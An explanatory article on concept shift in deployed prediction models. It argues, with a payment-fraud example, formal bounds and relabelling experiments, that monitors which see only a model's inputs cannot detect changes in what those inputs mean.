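# Concept shift in a crisis: when a model's inputs look normal but their meaning has changed

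## What an input monitor watches and what concept shift changes

Concept shift is a change in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. A model learns that relationship from past cases, such as old loan applications and records of who repaid. If the relationship changes after deployment, the correct prediction for the same application can change too. Epidemics, financial panics and sudden changes in the law can all cause concept shift.

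The direct way to catch such a change is to compare predictions with outcomes, but outcomes come late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the wait at 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and one to three years in consumer credit. Meanwhile, operators use *input monitors*, alarms that rely only on the model's inputs and outputs. An *outcome monitor* uses true outcomes, or partial or early evidence of them.

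### Four definitions

Write X for the input (an email, a patient record, a sensor reading) and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution of the two splits into a product:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, meaning how often each kind of email or patient turns up. P(Y|X) is the relation between inputs and outcomes, meaning how likely each outcome is for a given input. Four terms describe how these can change.

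- *Covariate shift*: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic starts to receive older patients, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to be ill as before.
- *Concept shift*: P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) changes too. A new tax law alters which taxpayers count as compliant, an example from Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*.
- *Pure concept shift*: P(Y|X) changes while the joint distribution of all inputs stays exactly the same. The textbook case, in Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, is a world where every cat becomes a "dog" overnight and every dog a "cat", while the photographs stay as they were.
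- *Label shift*: the frequencies of outcomes change, while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. Pneumonia becomes more common in January, but the X-ray of a pneumonia patient looks as it did in August.

Pure concept shift requires the joint distribution of all inputs to stay the same, which is stricter than requiring each input's own distribution to stay the same. For example, urgent emails and emails about bank details might each keep their usual share of the traffic, while most of the urgent emails are now about bank details. A monitor that checks one variable at a time would miss this change, but one that checks the combination could find it. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, therefore reserves "strict concept shift" for cases where the joint distribution of the inputs doesn't change. What counts as an input also depends on the system.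 For language models, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy, as well as the prompts, as places where drift can start.

Label shift is usually a form of concept shift as well. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider a model that predicts pneumonia only from whether a patient coughs. In ordinary times a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia. During an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially, even though people with pneumonia are as likely to cough as before. The share of patients who cough also rises, so this change is visible in the inputs.

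Real examples are harder to classify than textbook ones. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, and a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as an example of concept shift. But if lenders care about a person's income relative to everyone else's, the same salary means something different after wages rise, so rising wages become an example of concept shift.

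The literature uses "concept drift" in two senses. Webb, Hyde and colleagues define it as any change in P(X,Y) and call a change in P(Y|X) "class drift". Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it the same way but call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift". Solozobov uses "concept drift" to mean a change in P(Y|X). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) credits Moreno-Torres and colleagues with trying to settle the terminology in 2012, with "dataset shift" as the general term and "concept shift" as one type of it, but "concept drift" is still used in both senses. From here on, concept shift means only a change in P(Y|X).

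### Three families of input monitor

Suppose a firm's payment system reads 10,000 emails from suppliers each week, and 500 of them ask the firm to send future payments to a new bank account. A model reads each request and decides whether to make the change. Three kinds of monitor could check the model.

A *novelty score* measures how unusual a single email is. The model turns the email into a list of numbers, its features, and the monitor measures how far they lie from the features of the training emails. In a common version, the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor finds the nearest cluster of training examples and measures the distance to its centre, scaled by how widely the training examples spread in each direction. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a large distance in feature space and a new kind of input are different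 things, and their experiment shows that a novelty score can miss inputs that are new. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The distance score barely separated the dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

A *batch test* compares this week's emails with a reference week to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such tests in *Failing Loudly*. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the two weeks' cumulative curves, one variable at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses whole inputs and compares the two weeks' average positions in a transformed space. A domain classifier is a second model trained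 to tell old emails from new ones, and if it beats chance on held-out emails, the inputs have changed. These tests don't show whether any particular email is unusual. With a single example, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton note, the problem becomes anomaly detection, which is what the novelty score is for.

Industry also relies on the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a variable into bins and adds up, over the bins,

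(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

with an alarm by convention above 0.2. Suppose requests for new bank details doubled from 5% to 10% of the firm's emails. The index on that variable would come to about 0.04, far below the alarm level, although an ordinary significance test on 10,000 emails would find the rise overwhelming. Much depends, then, on the choice of statistic, even when the change is entirely in the inputs.

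Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five such detectors raise false alarms by drawing thirty daily batches from the reference data itself. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm on all thirty days. With 200 a day, it did so on between one and two days. The KS test averaged less than one false alarm a month at every batch size. A single daily test at the 5% level should produce one or two by chance, so the exact rates, which come from one dataset and five random seeds, deserve some caution. When Singh shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years, the KS test caught the change on as many as 90% of days, while MMD with its default settings caught almost nothing. A monitor may therefore raise an alarm when nothing has changed, or miss a real change because its detector is poor.

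The third family uses *the model's own confidence* or *disagreement between models*. The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model gives to its top answer. It measures how clearly the model favours one possible answer over the others, which, as Li and colleagues point out, is different from whether the input is unfamiliar. For disagreement, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give a three-step procedure. They train the model so that it yields many slightly different versions of itself, all compatible with the training data. To establish what is normal, they take batches of familiar inputs, count how often each version's answer differs from the main model's, and keep the largest of these disagreement rates for each batch. In deployment they compute the same number and raise an alarm when it exceeds, say,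 95% of the normal values. This is sensible because where equally good models disagree, the training data did not settle the answer. But the proof that links disagreement to falling accuracy assumes that there is no concept shift, meaning that the true rule connecting inputs to answers is the same in training and in deployment.

### A fraud wave that leaves the emails unchanged

In normal times, 10 of the 500 weekly requests (2%) are fraudulent. Then a crisis leaves suppliers' offices half empty and gives criminals more openings, and the number of fraudulent requests rises to 100 a week (20%). The firm still receives 10,000 emails, 500 of them still ask for new bank details, and their wording hasn't changed.

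Suppose the model approves every request that reads like the genuine ones in its training data, and the fraudulent requests read like them too. If an average fraud costs the firm L, the weekly loss rises from 10L to 100L. A stricter model that held back half of all requests for a telephone check would stop half the frauds in both periods, so the loss would still rise tenfold, from 5L to 50L. The share of the 500 requests that are genuine falls from 98% to 80%.

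The monitors have no change in the inputs to detect. Each email is as close to the training examples as before, so novelty scores do not rise. Requests for new bank details make up 5% of the traffic in both periods and use the same phrases, so the batch tests compare two samples from the same distribution. Because the text is of the same kind, the model still estimates the chance of fraud at about 2%, with the same confidence, and rival models disagree as often as they did before. According to Solozobov's survey of monitoring signals, disagreement between models can detect concept drift. It can do so when the inputs change as well, or when one of the models has learned from recent outcomes, which makes the comparison a form of outcome monitoring.

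Solozobov also simulated pure concept shift on 1.37 million loans from the credit company Lending Club, changing the outcomes but not the applications. None of the monitoring metrics changed at all in any time window. This follows from how the metrics are calculated, since they don't use outcomes, and a general proof extends the result to any monitor built from inputs alone.

A reader may suspect that the example is rigged, and in two respects it is. It holds the number of requests at 500. Had the 490 honest requests kept coming and 100 fraudulent ones arrived on top, the total would have been 590, and a simple count might have caught it. It also requires fraudulent emails to look like honest ones. Let f(x) be the frequency of some feature x, such as the word "urgent", among fraudulent requests, and g(x) its frequency among honest ones. When the fraudulent share rises from 2% to 20%, the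 overall frequency of x changes by

0.18 × (f(x) − g(x))

If "urgent" appears in 60% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones, its overall share rises from 11% to 20%, or from 55 emails a week to 100, so there is a change for a batch test to detect. If f and g are equal for every feature and every combination of features, the change is zero. The fraud wave is then both label shift and pure concept shift. Lipton and colleagues' method for detecting label shift from a model's outputs has the same limit, because it fails when the model cannot tell the classes apart.

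How close real fraud comes to that limit is an empirical question, but fraudsters have an incentive to approach it because their success depends largely on looking genuine. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes attackers who change the underlying fraud while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate transactions.

### Four cases

Either factor in P(X) × P(Y|X) can change without the other, so the inputs can change while their meaning stays the same, and vice versa. The four possible combinations are no change and the real, virtual and mixed drift described by Khan and Sadaoui.

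| Did the inputs change? | Did their meaning change? | Name | In the payment system | Input monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No shift | An ordinary week | Silent, apart from false alarms |
| Yes | No | Covariate shift | New suppliers write in another language; 2% of requests are still fraudulent | Can raise an alarm |
| No | Yes | Pure concept shift | The same emails; 20% of requests are fraudulent | Silent, apart from false alarms |
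| Yes | Yes | Concept shift with changed inputs | Requests triple, and 20% are fraudulent | Can raise an alarm, but only about the inputs |

When rows share an entry in the last column, the monitor can't distinguish between them. It may stay quiet in both an ordinary week and a disastrous one, and it may raise an alarm over either a harmless batch of new suppliers or a fraud wave that also brings extra traffic. Solozobov built the loan experiment around this second ambiguity. One scenario changed only the applications, while another changed them in the same way and also changed the outcomes. A monitor without outcomes cannot tell the two scenarios apart.

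Covariate shift can also be harmful. A model may have learned the relation between inputs and outcomes badly in regions where it had few examples, and a crisis can produce many inputs from those regions. In that case, the operator needs an alarm about the inputs.

Input shift and concept shift are logically separate, but they can happen together. A pandemic or a bank run can change what people write, buy and suffer from in the same week that it changes what those things mean. An input monitor may then raise an alarm because the inputs changed, even though that change is only loosely related to the damage. The monitor's value in an emergency depends on how often this happens. Which of the four cases does a societal crisis produce, and in what proportion?

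## Establishing what inputs alone can reveal

Solozobov's metrics did not detect the altered loan outcomes, and a short proof shows that no metric computed from inputs alone could have detected them.

### The proof for unchanged inputs

Suppose a monitor receives a batch of N inputs, X = (X₁, …, X_N), and raises an alarm when some number T(X) is too high. Let P₀ be the distribution of batches in calm times and P₁ the distribution in the crisis. Under pure concept shift, P₀ and P₁ are the same.

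1. The alarm rule sorts all possible batches into those that trigger an alarm, the set A, and those that don't.
2. The chance of an alarm is P₀(A) in calm times and P₁(A) in the crisis. Because the distributions are the same, both chances equal one number, a.
3. The monitor therefore catches the crisis with probability a and is correctly silent in calm times with probability 1 − a. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is ½(a + 1 − a) = ½.

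If the distribution of inputs stays the same when their meaning changes, a detector that sees only the inputs does no better than a coin toss. Lowering its alarm threshold raises the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by the same amount, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The proof holds for any N and any T, from a simple count to the output of a very large neural network. It also covers monitors that add up small deviations day after day until the total crosses a threshold. As Sanderink points out, such a total is still a function of the inputs, only over a longer period. If the inputs over that whole period have the same distribution as before, the same three steps apply.

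Confidence and disagreement between models can't reveal pure concept shift, because once training has fixed the models' weights, both depend only on the inputs. The same is true of feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction. All of these measures may have tracked the model's errors well in the past, but that link was established using past outcomes, and under pure concept shift the measures stay the same after the link breaks.

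The proof applies to any monitor that has no information about recent outcomes. It does not cover attributions of the model's errors, because these use outcomes, while attributions of its predictions do not. Nor does it cover a monitor that an operator retrains every month on fresh outcomes, since the new weights carry information about them. A new data source, such as a news feed, is just another input, so the proof still applies unless the feed's own distribution has changed.

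### When the inputs change slightly

Real inputs rarely stay exactly the same, so a graded version of the result is more useful. The total variation distance δ between P₀ and P₁ is the largest gap between P₀(A) and P₁(A) over all possible sets of batches A. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Sanderink proves that for any monitor computed from the inputs

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ)

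The proof combines two standard facts, the first of which is Le Cam's two-point lemma. A monitor with alarm set A has balanced accuracy ½(P₁(A) + 1 − P₀(A)), which is ½ plus half the gap between P₁(A) and P₀(A). That gap is at most δ, so balanced accuracy is at most ½(1 + δ). A monitor reaches this bound if it raises an alarm for exactly the batches that are more likely in the crisis than in calm times.

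The second fact, the data-processing inequality, is that computing something from data can't move two distributions further apart. Any set of scores corresponds to the set of batches that produce them, so any difference that shows up in the scores was already present in the batches. Some differences between batches may disappear in the computation, so a confidence score can lose information about the shift but can't add any.

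Sanderink calls the mathematics deliberately elementary and the case δ = 0 folklore among researchers who study drift. The graded bound is still useful because it quantifies "slightly". If δ is 0.1, balanced accuracy is at most 55%. Equivalently, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most δ, so a monitor tuned to raise false alarms 5% of the time would catch at most 15% of crises. If an operator runs that monitor weekly for five years and one of those weeks is a crisis, the operator should expect about 13 false alarms and at most 0.15 genuine ones, so at best roughly one alarm in 87 is real.

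### Why a batch can reveal what no single input does

The δ in the bound depends on what the monitor takes as input. For a monitor that scores one email at a time, δ is the distance between single emails. For a batch test, it is the distance between batches, which can be much larger.

If inputs are independent and the distribution of each has shifted by δ, the distance between batches of N inputs is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. This is because one can pair calm emails with crisis emails so that the emails in each pair match with probability 1 − δ. All N pairs then match with probability (1 − δ)^N, and no monitor can separate two identical batches. With a shift of 0.001 per email and 1,000 emails, the batch distance is at most 0.63 and balanced accuracy is at most about 82%, compared with at most 50.05% for a single email.

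| Shift per input | Limit with 1 input | With 100 | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50.005% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.001 | 50.05% | 54.8% | 81.6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 81.7% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

These limits are ceilings, and how near a monitor can get depends on the kind of change. If one crisis email in 1,000 contains a phrase that no earlier email contained, a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the phrase appears catches 63% of crisis batches and raises no false alarms in calm times. Its balanced accuracy is 82%, exactly the limit. If a common word instead rises from 50.0% of emails to 50.1%, the shift per email is again 0.001, but the expected count in a batch of 1,000 rises only from 500 to 501, while chance alone moves it by about 16 in either direction. Even the best test on that word reaches only about 51% balanced accuracy,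 and it would need about 800,000 emails to reach 82%.

Independence matters as well. Emails that react to the same news tend to resemble each other, and averaging them removes less noise than the batch size suggests. Sanderink gives the variance of an average score over N inputs as

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

where σ² is the variance of one score and ρ the average correlation between two of them. If ρ is 0.05, an average over 1,000 emails is about as precise as one over 20 independent emails, and no batch size would bring it above that. A crisis that makes inputs resemble each other more can thus blunt a monitor that relies on averages.

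The same clustering can also reveal the crisis. If each email looks normal alone but near-identical emails now arrive in bursts, the single-email distance is zero while the batch distance is not. A statistic that measures how similar the emails are could detect the change. A crisis is therefore undetectable by any batch test only if the joint distribution of the whole batch stays the same, including how closely its emails resemble one another.

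### Relabelling experiments

Sanderink tested both sides of the bound on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right on 93.9% of ordinary test images. A second model predicted the size of the classifier's error on each image, and the monitor averaged those predictions over a batch.

The visible half of the test used 95 batches of 10,000 images, one for each of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The monitor separated badly damaged batches from the rest with an AUROC of 0.955. Some batches were labeled "concept shift" because the corruption could change what an image showed. The monitor did just as well on those, since changing what an image shows also changes its pixels.

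To test the invisible kind of shift, Sanderink kept 10,000 images fixed and shuffled their labels in 95 different ways. The classifier's average error (cross-entropy loss) ranged from 0.46 to 16.26, but the monitor's reading stayed the same, and its AUROC was 0.500. Seven other label-free methods, including average confidence and disagreement between two models, also fell to 0.500, after scoring at least 0.998 at telling accurate from inaccurate batches under visible corruption. A comparison score computed from the true errors stayed at 1.000.

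Sanderink acknowledges that the result was certain in advance, because identical images must produce identical scores. The experiment therefore illustrates the proof and shouldn't count as independent evidence for it. It does show that a monitor's success at detecting visible changes is little evidence that it will detect a change in meaning. An operator who had tested these tools on blurred and noisy images would have had good reason to trust them.

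The outcome of a second experiment was harder to predict. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) studied tabular foundation models, which learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then classify rows of a new table from a few labelled examples, without retraining. Their monitor briefly adjusts the model's last layers to try to change its predictions on a new batch while still classifying a set of old, labelled rows correctly. If both are easy to achieve, the new rows probably differ from the old ones.

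They applied two kinds of shift at full strength to ten datasets. Concept shift relabelled the classes, and label shift changed how common each class was. Concept shift cut accuracy by between 52 and 98 percentage points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the monitor's AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. The monitor detected label shift on seven datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.92, even though label shift hardly affected accuracy. It missed label shift on two datasets, bank marketing and diabetes readmission, where members of different classes have similar inputs, so even a large change in the class mix barely altered the inputs.

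The exception to the first result was Covertype, a dataset of forest plots, where the AUROC under relabelling rose from 0.57 to 0.79. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues traced this to their sampling procedure, which drew rows class by class. Relabelling therefore gave a slightly different set of rows, and the monitor detected the difference. Pure concept shift takes some care to produce, even in a laboratory.

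### Assumptions that make detection possible

Some methods estimate changes in outcomes from inputs alone by assuming that certain relationships have not changed. Their estimates are reliable only to the extent that this assumption holds.

Label shift is the most common choice. In the payment system from the previous section, "urgent" appeared in 60% of fraudulent requests and 10% of honest ones. If those two rates hold, the share of requests containing the word reveals the share that are fraudulent:

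estimated fraud share = (share with "urgent" − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10)

Lipton and colleagues' method works on the same principle, with the model's predictions in place of the word. The table applies the formula to 500 requests.

| What happened | Requests with "urgent" | True fraud share | Estimated fraud share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 55 | 2% | 2% |
| A fraud wave with the usual wording | 100 | 20% | 20% |
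| Honest suppliers, short of cash, use the word twice as often | 104 | 2% | 21.6% |
| A fraud wave in which fraudsters use the word as rarely as honest suppliers | 50 | 20% | 0% |

The estimate is exact when the assumption holds, but when it fails, the firm either suspects hundreds of honest suppliers or concludes that fraud has disappeared during a fraud wave. The firm can't tell which case it is in from the count of "urgent", because the counts in the second and third rows differ by only four emails, while the true fraud shares differ by a factor of ten.

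Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a looser assumption called *sparse joint shift*. The outcome and a few of the input features may change together, but given those, the remaining features must be distributed as before. Under this assumption, the firm in the third row could estimate its fraud rate correctly if it had another clue. Suppose half of fraudulent requests and 5% of honest ones name a foreign bank, whether or not they contain "urgent". Then 5.9% of all requests would still name a foreign bank, as in an ordinary week, and the same arithmetic applied to that clue would give the correct fraud rate of 2%.

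However, the firm has to know which feature changed. With only these two clues, the emails are equally consistent with a second explanation, in which "urgent" kept its meaning, the foreign-bank clue changed, and 21.6% of requests are fraudulent. If only one clue had changed, a third clue that had kept its old meaning would show which one. But a crisis that makes suppliers write more urgently may well make them move their accounts too. If 10% of honest suppliers now named a foreign bank, the firm would estimate from that clue that 13% of requests were fraudulent when the true rate was still 2%. Sparse joint shift is therefore a risky assumption when a whole society has changed, though it is reasonable when only one form or sensor has.

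The disagreement method of Nguyen, Shui and colleagues rests on the strongest assumption, that there is no concept shift at all. If that assumption is false, the method can miss exactly the damage the operator was worried about.

### Does visible change warn of hidden change?

One objection is that pure concept shift is rare. If a crisis usually changes the inputs too, monitoring them will trigger an alarm even when it can't detect the dangerous change in what they mean.

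The best evidence for this view comes from psychology. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, analysed two projects in which laboratories around the world had repeated the same experiments. Their data cover 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses. Researchers can check the view directly by using the result at one site and the participants' characteristics to predict the result at another, then comparing the prediction with what the second laboratory found.

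Analysts usually make such a prediction by reweighting. If the second site has more older participants, the analyst gives older participants at the first site more weight, and likewise for gender, education, income and political ideology. This is enough if the sites differ only by covariate shift, but here the prediction intervals that should have contained the second site's result 95% of the time did so less often. Reweighting sometimes made the intervals less reliable because it understated the remaining uncertainty. So even though the laboratories were trying to run identical experiments, people with the same recorded characteristics responded differently at different sites, which is concept shift.

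Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of the two shifts. They measured the visible shift as the typical difference between the sites' average characteristics, in standard deviations. For the hidden shift, they took the average difference between the second site's results and the results predicted from the first site's data for people with the same characteristics. They divided this by the standard deviation of the part of the results that the characteristics don't explain. The hidden shift was usually smaller, and it tended to be larger where the visible shift was larger. Prediction intervals that assumed the hidden shift was no larger than the visible one reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses and were much narrower than intervals built for the worst case.

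This supports the objection. The visible change often gave a usable limit on the size of the hidden change, although it did not explain it. But this pattern depends on measuring both shifts in standard deviations, and a shift that is small in those units can still be harmful. When a model's inputs explain little of the outcome, the unexplained part is large, and a modest fraction of it may outweigh the visible shift's entire effect.

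They explain this with a model of *random shift*, which divides all combinations of visible characteristics and hidden conditions into many small cells, each equally likely at the first site. To get the second site, the model multiplies each cell's probability by its own independent random number, then rescales so that the total is one. Because the disturbance favours no direction, it moves visible and hidden quantities by similar amounts, measured in standard deviations. The hidden shift is somewhat smaller because part of the variation in an experiment's results comes from who received the treatment, which the experimenters hold fixed.

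A deployed predictor usually involves no randomised treatment. If the outcome depends only on visible inputs and hidden conditions, the random-shift model no longer implies that the hidden shift is smaller than the visible one, only that the two are typically similar in size. With many inputs and little sampling noise, the hidden shift would then exceed the visible one in about a third of cases. So even where random shift is a fair description, the visible shift limits the hidden one less tightly for a credit model than for a psychology experiment.

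A crisis fits the description badly. An epidemic or a bank run is one large cause pushing millions of cases the same way, and the cells do not receive independent random numbers. What matters then is how closely the inputs follow the condition that is being pushed. Take a single input whose correlation with a hidden condition is r, and let the outcome follow the hidden condition. If the crisis moves that condition by k standard deviations and the input responds to it as it always has, the input moves by r × k. Under a linear relationship, the part of the condition that the input doesn't predict moves by k√(1 − r²), so

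hidden shift / visible shift = √(1 − r²) / r

With a correlation of 0.1, the hidden shift is ten times the visible one. The rule that visible change limits hidden change holds only when the correlation is above about 0.71. At zero correlation, the shift is pure concept shift, with no visible change. The fraud wave in the payment system is an example of this. By Jin and colleagues' measure, its hidden shift is about 1.3 standard deviations, because the fraud rate rises by 0.18 and the standard deviation of a 2% event is 0.14.

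Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings where experimenters try to keep conditions the same and differences arise from many small accidents. They also describe an extreme case in which researchers make the observed characteristics identical across sites while hidden ones differ. They conclude that no one could then gauge the hidden shift without further information.

But a directed shift doesn't always break the rule. In a further dataset, researchers had deliberately chosen 13 panels of participants to be unlike one another. The visible shift still exceeded the hidden shift for most pairs, and by a wider margin than before. Jin and colleagues suggest that the researchers had picked panels that differed in observable ways, so the deliberate part of the shift was mostly visible. What a shift acts on therefore matters more than whether it is directed. A flood that closes half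 a firm's branches changes things the firm records, while a fraudster deliberately changes things it doesn't.

The objection is right that pure concept shift is probably rare and that many crises will set off an input monitor. But the alarm detects only a change in the inputs, and the bound shows how little that may reveal about the outcomes. For example, two lockdowns might disrupt a firm's email traffic in similar ways, with fraud rising in only one of them. If the distance between calm traffic and traffic in either lockdown is 0.9, a monitor could reach up to 95% balanced accuracy on whether anything has changed. If the distance between the two lockdowns is only 0.1, the limit on whether fraud has risen is 55%. The alarm could go off in both lockdowns and be nearly useless for deciding whether to stop the payments.

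## Working out which parts of a crisis reach the inputs

The two lockdowns differ in the number of criminals imitating suppliers, a factor outside the emails. The firm can't observe this number, but it can identify it as a factor and consider how it would affect the emails and the fraud rate. Operators of other models can do the same for other crises before they arrive, which gives them a rough idea of what their input monitors could detect.

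### The crisis as a hidden variable

Let U be a condition that affects outcomes but is not among the model's inputs, such as an epidemic, a change of law or a wave of fraud. To find how likely an outcome is for a given input, divide the cases with that input into groups by the value of U, and average over the groups:

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) × P(u|X)

The sum runs over all values u of the hidden condition. P(Y|X,u) is the probability of the outcome given both the input and that value, and P(u|X) is how common that value is among cases with that input.

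In the payment system, let U be either "calm" or "fraud wave". A request for new bank details is fraudulent 2% of the time in calm weeks and 20% of the time during a wave. If one training week in twenty fell in a wave, the model learns the average, 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%, which is too high for calm weeks and too low for a wave. Concept shift is then a change in U, which was not among the model's inputs. When a wave begins, the weight on "fraud wave" jumps from 5% to 100%, and the correct estimate for the same email jumps from 2.9% to 20%.

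Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that shifts between datasets usually come from a change in how common each hidden condition (U) is. They assume that once U is known, inputs and outcomes are related in the same way as before. Almost any shift fits this assumption if U is defined broadly enough, so the assumption is mostly a way of describing shifts and says little about their causes. It is still useful because it requires the operator to name what changed.

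Whether a crisis causes concept shift depends on which inputs a system has. Suppose two lenders serve the same waiters. Waiters with a steady income repay 95% of their loans, those with a reduced income repay 80%, and a lockdown raises the share with a reduced income from 20% to 70%. One lender's model takes income as an input. Its applications now look very different, but the repayment rate at each income level is unchanged, so the lockdown is a covariate shift. The other lender's model takes only the job title. Its applications look the same as before, but the repayment rate for waiters has fallen from 92% to 84.5%, so for this lender the lockdown is a pure concept shift.

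Reddy and colleagues prove a general version of this under their assumptions, showing that inputs reduce concept shift and increase the visible shift when they add information about the outcome that the model doesn't already have. An operator can sometimes remedy concept shift by adding such an input, but only if the model has learned what the input means. The first lender's training data already included waiters with reduced incomes, but a model given the new input "pandemic: yes" in March 2020 would have had no past cases to learn from.

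### Four routes from a crisis to a model

A crisis can affect the outcome alone. Suppose a court ruling makes a class of debts unenforceable. Borrowers fill in the same applications, but fewer of them repay. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) show in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that if the outcome influences none of the inputs, a change in how the outcome arises alters P(Y|X) but leaves P(X) as it was. A quick test for this condition is whether the inputs were recorded before the outcome. A loan application comes before the default, so the default can't have shaped it. Models that forecast later events from earlier records are therefore more exposed to changes that don't show in the inputs than models that diagnose a condition from its symptoms.

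Other crises affect only the inputs. If a storm closes a bank's branches, more applications will come from young people who apply online, but a young applicant is as likely to repay as before. An input monitor can detect this covariate shift, which does little harm where the model has learned well how the inputs relate to repayment. Fewer crises are of this kind than it may seem, because the inputs must include everything through which the crisis affects the outcome. The lockdown changed only the waiters' incomes, and this caused concept shift for the lender that didn't record income.

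A crisis can also change the inputs by changing how common an outcome is, which is called label shift. For example, an epidemic makes more people ill, so more people cough. Payment fraud affects the inputs in the same way, because a request is fraudulent before anyone writes the email, but an email that carefully imitates a genuine request can hide any sign of the fraud.

In the mixed case, U affects inputs and outcomes separately. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a drug that doctors prescribe more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. Suppose a hospital's model has no record of severity and predicts recovery from whether a patient received the drug. Doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Among severe cases, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among mild cases, the figures are 95% and 90%.

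If the share of severe cases rises from 20% to 50%, the share of patients on the drug rises from 32% to 50%, which a batch test can detect. Recovery among patients on the drug falls from 72.5% to 59%, although the drug helps each kind of patient as much as before. Suppose instead that at another hospital severity stays the same, but doctors start giving the drug to more of the mild cases. The share of patients on the drug could again rise from 32% to 50%, but recovery among them would rise to about 81%. The input monitor would give the same reading at both hospitals, but the model would overestimate recovery among treated patients at the first and underestimate it at the second.

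*Learning When the Concept Shifts* (2024) also treats hidden factors as a cause of change in both P(X) and P(Y|X). Reddy and colleagues consider this mixed case the usual one. They compared records from different settings in eight public datasets, on subjects such as food stamps, income and hospital readmission, and found covariate shift, concept shift and label shift in all eight. They measured each shift as mutual information, which is how much one learns about the data from knowing its setting.

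The published figures for concept shift are hard to accept. By an identity of information theory, covariate shift plus concept shift must equal label shift plus the change in the inputs typical of each outcome, but for hospital readmission the two sums are 2.13 and 0.18. If the other three measurements are right, the identity implies a concept shift of about 0.08 for readmission, and between 0.02 and 0.42 across the eight datasets. These values are all above zero, so they still support the conclusion that the shifts occur together. None of the eight comparisons was designed around a crisis.

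### One email, a batch and a count

In the version of the fraud wave where the 490 honest requests keep coming, the total rises from 500 to 590. An operator can look for this change in several places.

Testing a single email would find nothing unusual, because each request reads like a genuine one. Testing a batch of requests would also find nothing if the test compares only wording, because the mix of phrases is the same. A test of all the firm's email could find that requests for new bank details have risen from 5% to 5.8% of the traffic, but the population stability index for that variable would be about 0.001, well below its usual alarm level of 0.2.

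The clearest trace is in the volume of requests. If requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, weekly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 22. An extra 90 requests would then be about four standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance. Real counts usually vary more because suppliers react to the same month-ends and holidays. If the usual standard deviation were 60 requests, the same increase would be only 1.5 standard deviations and would not stand out.

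The timing of requests can reveal a change that doesn't show in the weekly total. Over a 40-hour week, 500 requests average 12 or 13 an hour. If a criminal group sent 50 requests within one hour, that hour would stand out even if the week's total were normal.

If the operator records how many emails arrive and when, those counts and times are inputs too. Pure concept shift then requires the emails, their number and their timing all to stay the same. Adding a counter therefore makes pure concept shift rarer, but it gives the operator no more information about the outcomes.

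This is why a volume alarm doesn't tell the operator what changed.

| What happened | Honest requests | Fraudulent requests | Total | Fraud share | Volume alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary week | 490 | 10 | 500 | 2% | No |
| Fraud rises and honest requests hold steady | 490 | 100 | 590 | 17% | Yes |
| A bank closes and 90 more suppliers move their accounts | 580 | 10 | 590 | 1.7% | Yes |
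| Fraud rises while some suppliers are shut | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% | No |

The two weeks with 590 requests set off the same alarm, although fraud is ten times as common in one as in the other. If the firm responded by freezing all payments, it would stop 100 frauds in the week with more fraud and delay 580 honest suppliers in the other. The week with the highest fraud share sets off no alarm, because the crisis increased fraudulent requests but also reduced honest ones. Such offsetting changes are plausible in a real emergency, when ordinary business often slows down.

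### When a familiar signal stops working

Crises have changed the right response to a familiar input in at least three ways. A signal may stop indicating what it used to, the rule for the right answer may change, or the action that follows a prediction may have new consequences.

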